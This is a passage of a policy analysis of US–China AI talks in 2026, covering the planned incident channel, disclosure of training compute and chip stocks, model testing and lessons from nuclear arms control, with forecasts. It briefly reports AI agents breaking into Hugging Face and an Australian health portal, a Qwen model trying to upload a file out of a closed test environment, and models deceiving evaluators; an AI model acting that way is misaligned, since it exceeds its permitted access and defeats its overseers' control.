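| Nuclear arms control, November 2023 | State Department, arms control | Foreign ministry, arms control |
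| AI, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry, North America and Oceania |
| AI, September 2026 | Treasury Secretary | Vice premier in charge of trade talks |

The nuclear veterans' best contacts, in the militaries and foreign ministries, are no longer in charge of the subject. But Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the participants in the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue never had.

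Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement that week. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American announcement calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese announcement calls it the "AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise nearly the same, and in both the governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

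They did not define what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel differs from the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people had compared it, because a government knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a private company's AI system has done.

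Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, covering incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm.

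The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, linked it to global governance of AI with the United Nations in a central role, Yeni Safak reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. The governments can exchange warnings without settling this disagreement, but it would be a problem if China proposed rules that apply to everyone.

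Unofficial groups can claim even less credit for the September agreement than for the Lima statement. The passages on AI in the two announcements do not mention them, and the publicly known proposal came from the Treasury. Events had also provided a reason to set up a channel. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts may have advised Bessent's staff privately, and years of meetings may have made the idea of a channel easier for Beijing to accept, but these possibilities are not evidence of influence.

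### Shenzhen and the next meeting

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes his prepared remarks, reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

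Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account, they promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

The agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly recorded. VOA notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems.

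Bessent's wording also leaves open how closely humans must supervise an AI system. If a commander approved an operation and an AI system then chose 200 targets, a human would have been involved in the decision even though nobody checked the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

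Military officials would be better placed than trade negotiators to work this out, and they are meeting. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November, and another in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 that focused on unsafe encounters between the two militaries. If the presidents want their understanding to affect how the armed forces use AI, they could add that subject to these talks, where the nuclear veterans' experience would again be relevant.

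Sources differ on whether the AI dialogue has already met. China's commerce ministry counts the September exchange as the first meeting, and both governments' announcements are consistent with this because they refer to the "next" one. But Yeni Safak calls the November talks inaugural. On October 8 a reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her answer is another sign that the foreign ministry was not running the dialogue.

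The two sides later chose the 27th for the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News that appeared after Bessent's speech. Their teams had been working on the agenda and participant list, both online and in person. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what came of it. The results that can be confirmed are therefore one exchange in September, an agreement to set up a channel, and the presidents' general promises in Shenzhen.

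The trade mechanism gives the dialogue senior attention and regular meetings; the September round of trade talks was the eighth. It also exposes the AI safety talks to trade disputes. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce comes up for renewal in January. If it collapses, Bessent and He may stop meeting, and the same officials would have to decide whether to keep the incident channel separate from the trade dispute.

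American experts have low expectations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied for now with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

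In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's offer to exchange best practices on the same subject, because companies could ignore best practices. Requirements would oblige each government to regulate its own companies, but in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

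## Would China disclose AI compute and capabilities?

Rules about what developers must do before releasing a model are of little use if neither government can tell whether the other's companies follow them. Each government would have to disclose something, and China disclosed very little in the nuclear talks. But a government could disclose at least four things about AI: the compute used to train one model, the country's total stock of AI chips, what a model can do, and incidents in which a model causes harm or escapes control.

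Secrecy protects AI differently from how it protects a small missile force, because an adversary cannot disable an AI model by learning how many operations were used to train it.

### The compute behind one model

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed training figures. Its model V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

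Outsiders can check whether these numbers fit together. For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time
- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 330 trillion operations per second on each chip

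An H800 can do at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for part of the work. Large training runs often reach a third of the 16-bit maximum, so 330 trillion operations a second is plausible. Excluding the later stages of training, and counting only the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek spent on the 14.8 trillion tokens, gives about 340 trillion.

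The calculation shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but they could still be false. If DeepSeek had used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.6 million hours but reported half of each, the result would still be 330 trillion operations a second per chip. A claim of 4 million hours would have given about 230 trillion, which is slow but believable. The check would catch only a gross understatement. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 hours, each chip would have needed to do about 2,300 trillion operations a second, more than an H800 can do.

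Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model. An inspector would need training logs or electricity records to confirm the number of training tokens and GPU hours. DeepSeek also excluded earlier research and trial runs from its total, so even an accurate figure would not show how much compute the company used in all.

Small errors in disclosed figures would matter for any rule with a numerical threshold. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵. Training on 4% more tokens would have put V4 over that threshold, and it may already be over, because the estimate leaves out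 the later stages of training. There is no sign that DeepSeek misreported the number of tokens, but outsiders could not detect an error of 4%.

DeepSeek has also become less open about its chips. Its V3 report gave the model's chip-hours in the abstract and described the company's computing cluster in a separate section. The V4 report gives no chip-hours in its abstract or introduction, and its table of contents lists no section on clusters.

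### Restricted chips

American export controls are the most likely reason for the change. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls and could legally sell it to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, so DeepSeek could name the chip without admitting to a violation.

V4 is more sensitive. Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* mentions reports that DeepSeek trained it on thousands of Nvidia's most advanced chips, called Blackwell, which smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched". The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, said DeepSeek used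 its chips for part of the training.

Outsiders may now be able to learn some of this from published models. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and their values depend partly on the hardware that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes the researcher Will DePue's November 2026 search for traces of these starting values in published Chinese models. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched an older Nvidia generation. DePue confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for the smaller version of V4 and for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

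DePue says the traces are evidence that the companies trained on Blackwell, but not proof. A company could create the starting values on a few Blackwell chips and do the rest of the training on other kinds of chips. His finding is also compatible with Huawei's claim, since DeepSeek could have used different chips at different stages.

If the method proves reliable, it gives Chinese companies a new reason to keep their models closed, or to generate the starting values on chips they are willing to disclose. Either would make it harder for outsiders to check their compute.

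### The national stock of chips

The compute used to train one model reveals little about how many chips a country has. At V3's rate, training the larger V4 model would take about 8 million H800 chip-hours, which is five weeks with 10,000 chips or three and a half days with 100,000. A country's total stock determines how many such models it can train and how many copies it can run at once.

Keeping its total stock of AI chips secret helps protect China from American export controls. If China disclosed a small stock, Washington would take it as proof that the controls were working and keep them, while a large stock would give Washington a reason to tighten them. Beijing would lose either way unless it got something in return. Secrecy about the total does not protect the chips from attack, because the number would not help an enemy destroy them and large data centers are hard to hide anyway.

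Access to better chips, the obvious thing for Washington to offer, may tempt China less than expected. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, but by late April, according to The Straits Times, disagreements in both countries over the terms had held up shipments.

Beijing has also shown that it distrusts the most convenient way of counting chips, which is to track them remotely. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. American legislators had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, and the regulator cited claims that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator may also have wanted to push Chinese companies toward domestic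 chips. Whatever its motive, Beijing is very unlikely to accept a count that depends on tracking devices in American hardware.

Chinese organizations are much more open about Chinese chips. The startup Zhipu said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, and Alibaba announced a data center with 10,000 of its own chips. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government publicized a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips used for the later stages of training a DeepSeek model. These announcements advertise China's progress, but they fall far short of disclosing a national total.

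DeepSeek wants to use more Chinese chips too. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors this was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese press report that DeepSeek will train its next model on Huawei chips.

A company that trains on Huawei chips has no smuggled hardware to hide, so it may publish more about each model. But a shift to Huawei chips would make China's total stock of AI chips harder for foreigners to estimate, because Nvidia's sales would account for less of it.

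### What the models can do

Foreign testers have had good access to Chinese civilian models. Alibaba had published more than 460 models in its Qwen family by August 2026 (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it without telling the developer.

The US government repeatedly tests Chinese AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes an early round of tests, in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. DeepSeek still published V4 after that evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own estimate, based on reasoning tests, was three to six months. The two estimates measure different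 things, so the gap does not show that DeepSeek exaggerated. But American officials could reach a less flattering conclusion without asking China for permission, and participants in the nuclear dialogue never could.

Private companies also test the models. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in a closed test environment.

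The open models are hard to use as evidence about Beijing because companies chose to publish them for commercial reasons, though the government has at least approved. Thorbecke argues in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that free models also serve a national purpose, because they weaken the advantage American companies hope to get from their huge spending. Publishing models has a commercial benefit that publishing a warhead count would not have had.

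Chinese AI companies may stop publishing their models when doing so no longer benefits them commercially. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba first kept a major model closed in September 2025. In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept several more closed, and the developer Z.ai did the same with one of its models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a need for revenue. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) reports that Alibaba then reversed itself in August and promised to publish its most powerful model. In November, however, Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model.

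Outsiders can still pay to use a closed model, but the developer runs it, can see the tests and can change the model at any time. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks. Foreign testers could see whether Qwen4-Max refuses to help with an attack, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it lacks the skill or has only learned to refuse.

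Secrecy protects military and offensive cyber systems much as it protects missiles. If the United States learned which software flaws a Chinese system could exploit, it would fix them and the system would lose much of its value. Software that searches for submarines or mobile missile launchers would also lose value if disclosed, because the other side could change how it hides them. Neither China nor the United States publishes such systems. Outsiders can therefore learn little from tests of civilian models about the capabilities that would matter most in a war.

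### Who can inspect a developer

China's government can already learn a lot about its own companies. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express), Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They can also require security assessments before a launch.

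Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators have the right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. China's rules give them no such right. China's latest AI safety framework, which is only guidance, recommends that developers validate safety during training and lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. The binding rules apply to services offered to the public, so they may not cover a model that a company or the military uses only internally.

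Beijing could use its inspection powers to check a Chinese company's figures and pass them to Washington, but Washington would then be relying on the Chinese government's word. Letting an American inspector into a Chinese laboratory would be a much larger concession, and existing Chinese law provides no obvious basis for it.

### Incidents

Governments benefit least from secrecy when an incident crosses a border. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The victim of such a breach will probably discover it and, without an explanation, may mistake it for a deliberate attack. A government that promptly warns the victim reveals little and may avoid retaliation.

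If a Chinese model escaped its test environment but never left the company's network, nobody abroad would know. Reporting the escape would embarrass the company and reveal what the model could do.

A useful warning might also have to include technical details, such as the software flaw that an agent is exploiting. The other side would need these details to protect its computers, but it could also use the flaw to attack someone else. Triolo told VOA that how long the planned incident channel lasts would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

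Neither government is likely to report an attack it carried out on purpose, so a country that receives no warning can't tell whether the other side attacked it, is hiding an accident, or doesn't know what its own companies' models are doing.

### American disclosure

American developers often reveal less about training than DeepSeek does. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Later that year President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US government publishes no national count of AI chips either.

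The imbalance in capabilities is even greater. American officials can download DeepSeek's best model, but the leading American companies keep their most powerful models closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. A Chinese negotiator could now complain about the secrecy of American AI models, much as the Americans complained about China's nuclear secrecy.

Washington would find it hard to correct this because Trump does not want to share the American lead. It could offer to exchange test results, which would not require either side to hand over a model. The Chinese results would be easier to believe because Americans could repeat many of the tests themselves, while China would have to take more of the American results on trust.

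### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The percentages are rough judgments. They assume that American export controls stay in force.

| Subject | Forecast | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one model | At least one leading Chinese developer publishes enough to estimate a new flagship's training compute, but none admits using banned chips | 80% | No leading developer gives both active parameters and tokens for a new flagship, or one admits using banned chips |
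| National chip stock | Beijing gives no total, either publicly or in talks with Washington | 95% | Any official total, even one that nobody can verify |
| Capabilities | Foreigners can still download a Chinese model less than a year behind the American frontier, but cannot test military systems | 85% | The best downloadable Chinese model falls a year or more behind, or China lets foreigners test a military system |
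| Incidents | If a Chinese model accidentally causes serious harm in the United States, Beijing warns Washington or promptly acknowledges it | 60% | Beijing stays silent or denies it after good evidence has emerged |

The forecast on incidents is the least certain because the channel has no public record of use, and 2027 may pass without a case that tests the forecast. China could also be more open than forecast by reporting an incident that a Chinese laboratory had contained, which would be stronger evidence of openness than a warning about damage Americans could already see.

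DeepSeek's V5 should provide an earlier test of why Chinese companies withhold information about compute. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Huawei chips and publishes the chip-hours again, export controls were probably the main reason it said less about V4. If it still omits the chip-hours, it is more likely protecting commercial secrets, as American developers do, and relaxing the controls would not make it much more open.

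## How far does the nuclear record predict the course of AI talks?

By the time American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, commentators were comparing AI talks with US–Soviet nuclear negotiations. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* says that few of these commentators seemed to have read much of the history. The US–China nuclear record is a closer comparison, because it involves the same two governments.

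### The argument from analogy

Many of the obstacles to the nuclear dialogue remain. The Communist Party controls which Chinese experts can meet Americans, and the 2023 counter-espionage law gives those experts more to fear. Travel has also become riskier for Americans. On November 30, 2026, US agencies warned companies that new Chinese rules include entry and exit bans on individuals, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

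The two countries still disagree about who should reassure whom. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". Tong Zhao writes in *MAD problem* (2026), an article on AI diplomacy, that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, and that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left officials wary of deals that could lock China into second-tier status. Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues said much the same about arms control.

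If these conditions produced the nuclear record, AI talks should have the same results. Experts would come to understand each other, officials would meet occasionally, and China would disclose little and accept no limits.

The Geneva meeting fits this forecast. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. According to *MAD problem*, the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety until the controls were lifted. The Biden administration never held a second AI meeting with China, just as the two defense ministries never held another nuclear seminar after the one in 2008. The intervals are also similar, with the nuclear seminar coming four years after the first Beijing round and Geneva five years after Tsinghua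 and Brookings began their unofficial dialogue.

### Why the record could be a poor guide

The first official AI meeting came no sooner than its nuclear counterpart. But the two governments met again on AI after 28 months, whereas the next official nuclear talks came more than fifteen years after the 2008 seminar. The shorter gap between AI meetings is the best evidence so far that AI talks differ from nuclear ones.

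The gap between the two countries is also smaller in AI. The American government estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, whereas the United States had at least six times as many warheads as China in 2004. A country eight months behind can accept an equal rule without making itself permanently inferior. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that the narrow gap complicates cooperation, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each country then has more to lose by slowing down. The 1972 missile defense treaty suggests that this problem can be overcome, since Moscow was approaching parity with Washington at the time.

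Companies, rather than governments, build the most advanced AI, and they can adopt common practices without a negotiation. *MAD problem* reports that Baidu and other large Chinese developers use open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate. Nuclear weapons laboratories had no equivalent. However, the article reports that unofficial meetings often lack the technical experts needed for progress on common standards.

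An AI accident could also harm both countries. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." In the nuclear dialogue, the shared threat from North Korea's weapons led to an unusually productive discussion in 2015. AI talks should likewise be most productive on criminals, terrorists and runaway AI agents, and least productive on each country's own military systems.

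Shared danger may not be enough to bring about cooperation until it has caused harm. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University expects real momentum only after "a tragic accident", and points to the global standards that followed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much milder, but the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel two months later.

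China's approach to AI talks partly resembles its approach to nuclear arms control, although it seems more eager for rules on AI and its diplomats have even suggested a pause in AI development. It proposed a no-first-use treaty while refusing to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it has supported global principles on AI more readily than detailed talks with Washington.

### The five assumptions of the Cold War method

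| Assumption | In the nuclear talks | In AI by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact creates a shared vocabulary | Took four to five years; some differences remained | Researchers share technical terms; governments have not defined "incident" |
| Technical argument can change positions | Little movement on missile defense | China takes extreme risks more seriously, probably because of new models |
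| Small measures build trust upward | Political disputes undid them | Leaders approved an incident channel; no public sign that it works |
| Disclosure can come before trust | China never gave a warhead total | Companies publish models; Beijing discloses very little |
| Unofficial talks prepare official ones | One official session in 2008, another in 2023 | Official talks in 2024 and 2026; no proven link to unofficial ones |

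AI researchers start with a much better shared vocabulary than the nuclear experts had, because they read the same papers and run similar tests. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, believes that reading the same papers could lead both governments to take reasonable steps without coordinating.

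Political terms are still a problem. The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on "super intelligence", according to Mint, but continued to call the subject AI. "Strategic stability" now describes the whole relationship, which is the broad Chinese sense of the term, not the American one. At a dinner in New York in November, Ambassador Xie Feng described the stability the two presidents had agreed to build as one of respect, fairness and equal footing, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

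Technical arguments should work better for AI than they did for missile defense, because each side can repeat an experiment on its own models. The missile defense dispute was largely about what future American presidents would do, which no experiment could settle. Chinese views of AI risk seem to have changed. In Geneva the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Two years later, after some initial skepticism, Chinese state media acknowledged the "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities" of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too dangerous to release publicly. But the model's capabilities probably did more to change Chinese views than anything American diplomats said.

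Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, doubts that the change is sincere and suggests that China voices concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". The documents released with DeepSeek's V4 partly support his view, since they omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. But Chinese companies may lack the time and money for more testing.

In 2026, the two countries have built trust in the order China favors, starting with leaders and then moving to working officials. Trump and Xi agreed to "work together" on AI in October 2025, almost a year before their negotiators discussed it. The Chinese navy also presented its November maritime safety talks with the US military as a way to carry out the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two presidents have met three times this year,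 so the Chinese theory is getting a fair test. If the incident channel still isn't working after so much goodwill between the leaders, poor relations between them cannot be the main obstacle.

Ding points out that data used to monitor a model's safety is hard to separate from data that would help a competitor build a better one. This makes disclosure difficult in a way that did not apply to warhead totals. Some people in China suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to take Chinese technology. The two countries could agree on common tests and keep the results to themselves. Singer would let them discuss how to organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that make it reveal sensitive data. Under such an arrangement, China would disclose its methods but not its results, whereas in the nuclear talks the Americans most wanted the numbers.

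Official AI talks now exist, so unofficial meetings no longer have to lead to them and could instead support the officials, as Santoro recommended for nuclear talks. He also warned against expecting too much from expert communities, since those in the United States and Russia did not prevent or limit the collapse of relations between their countries.

### Export controls in the place of missile defense

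China complained about missile defense throughout the nuclear dialogue, and it now complains about American controls on AI chips. Washington would not accept limits on missile defense, and many American experts do not want to bargain over chips. Singer rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would keep export controls off the agenda.

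Washington can also expand both while talks are going on. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centers anywhere in the world to have an American license to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese spokesman called the new restrictions "economic coercion" that violated the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

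The parallel between missile defense and export controls fails because missile defense could take away China's ability to retaliate, whereas export controls mostly delay its AI development. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese company with a fifth of an American competitor's computing power. A training run that takes the American company two months would take the Chinese company ten, so its model would arrive eight months later. That delay is a disadvantage, but it gives neither country a reason to fire first in a crisis.

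The eight-month delay could be decisive if the first country to build a self-improving AI gained a lasting advantage, as some people in the American technology industry believe. Chip controls would then threaten China much as missile defense does. But *MAD problem* reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". As long as Beijing agrees with them, the controls should be less of an obstacle to talks than missile defense was to arms control.

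Experts also have less to clear up about American intentions in AI talks than they did in nuclear ones. The Americans said their homeland missile defenses were not aimed at China, and the Chinese did not believe them. But Washington says openly that its chip controls are meant to restrict China.

Washington can relax chip controls quickly by issuing licenses, but it may get little in return. Bessent said on November 20 that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy with a license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China also has bargaining power it lacked on missile defense, because American manufacturers need its rare earths.

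In 2024 the controls stopped a serious discussion of AI safety. On the day the new rule took effect, China promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI. But it had also threatened countermeasures, so the dispute could still damage the talks.

### Equal treatment in the place of no-first-use

Xie's call for respect, fairness and equal footing resembles China's old request for a no-first-use pledge, because in both cases the weaker country asks the stronger one to accept its position.

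A no-first-use pledge would have ruled out a specific act and alarmed Japan and South Korea. Equal treatment is much vaguer, so Washington could grant some of it without giving up much, for example by sending delegations of equal rank or agreeing that both countries must report the same kinds of incidents. Bessent already says he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", as quoted by The Straits Times. But if Beijing decides that equality means access to the same chips, this demand becomes part of the export control dispute.

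China has not publicly made equal treatment a condition for talking about AI. This is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems, because China made no-first-use a condition for negotiating limits on nuclear arms, and the United States has not asked it to accept limits on AI.

The presidents' reported understanding on military AI more closely resembles China's no-first-use pledge, since both are promises about future conduct that are hard to verify. American nuclear experts gave little weight to China's pledge, but Bessent counts the AI understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

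Yao recalls in Roberts's volume that the nuclear dialogue also explored extending no-first-use pledges to cyberspace and outer space. AI agents that carry out cyberattacks would be an obvious subject for such a pledge, but a government would struggle to say who had gone first if it could not tell who launched an attack or whether it was deliberate.

### Disagreement over the comparison

Several American writers use nuclear history to argue against AI agreements. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because China is behind in critical areas and intends to cheat while Americans obey the law, as the paper says the Soviets did in nuclear arms control. Sullivan describes nearly the same suspicion on the Chinese side, and this mutual distrust makes binding limits very unlikely.

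The US–China nuclear record offers little support for the charge that China cheats, because the two countries never had a bilateral arms limit for China to break. The closest case is the disputed test of 2020. The charge is also a weak argument against a channel for communicating about incidents, since each country would have its own reasons to use one.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, another American think tank, accepts the Cold War hotline as a model but rejects binding commitments. It warns that Treasury officials will negotiate formal frameworks because these look like results after a summit. MacCarthy and Schonander also prefer exchanging technical best practices to a deal modeled on arms control. These recommendations fit what the nuclear dialogue did best, which was helping each side understand how the other thought.

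Chinese experts more often want a global system. During their April visit to Washington, Xue and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for worldwide efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. If AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, the relevant precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material in many countries, rather than a treaty between two rivals. But the United States and China have about 90% of the world's most advanced computing power, so a global system would still depend on them.

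### Predictions

The percentages are judgments made at the start of December 2026. The last column gives a forecast based on the nuclear record alone.

| Prediction | Deadline | Chance | From the nuclear record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments confirm an official AI round held after September 2026 | March 31, 2027 | 80% | Unlikely: the official sessions of 2008 and 2023 had no prompt successor |
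| Both governments say the incident channel is working | June 30, 2027 | 55% | Unlikely |
| Washington formally trades looser chip controls for Chinese AI safety commitments | December 31, 2027 | 7% | Very unlikely: it never traded away missile defense |
| If Washington approves at least $5 billion in arms for Taiwan during 2027, official AI talks meet within a year of the approval | December 31, 2028 | 70% | Unlikely |
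| The two countries sign a binding agreement limiting AI development | December 31, 2028 | 3% | Very unlikely |

Trump has been holding up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and said in May that it could be a bargaining chip with China. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reports that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, thinks approval may be only a matter of time and could come in smaller packages. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship.

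China has carried out such threats before. Disputes over Taiwan led it to halt military exchanges in 2008, climate talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024. It also suspended maritime safety talks from August 2022 to April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A similar 20-month break would make the Taiwan prediction wrong.

A break in the AI talks would probably be shorter than one in the nuclear talks, mainly because trade negotiators run the AI talks and China has more to lose by refusing to meet them. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, says Xi's goal in Shenzhen was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". China may well cancel one AI meeting in protest and then attend the next.

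The trade talks may be a greater danger to the AI talks. In late November Washington announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that they could double if the trade talks collapsed. The truce runs out in early January. If it lapses and Trump approves the Taiwan package soon afterwards, the chance of another round of AI talks within a year falls to about 50%.
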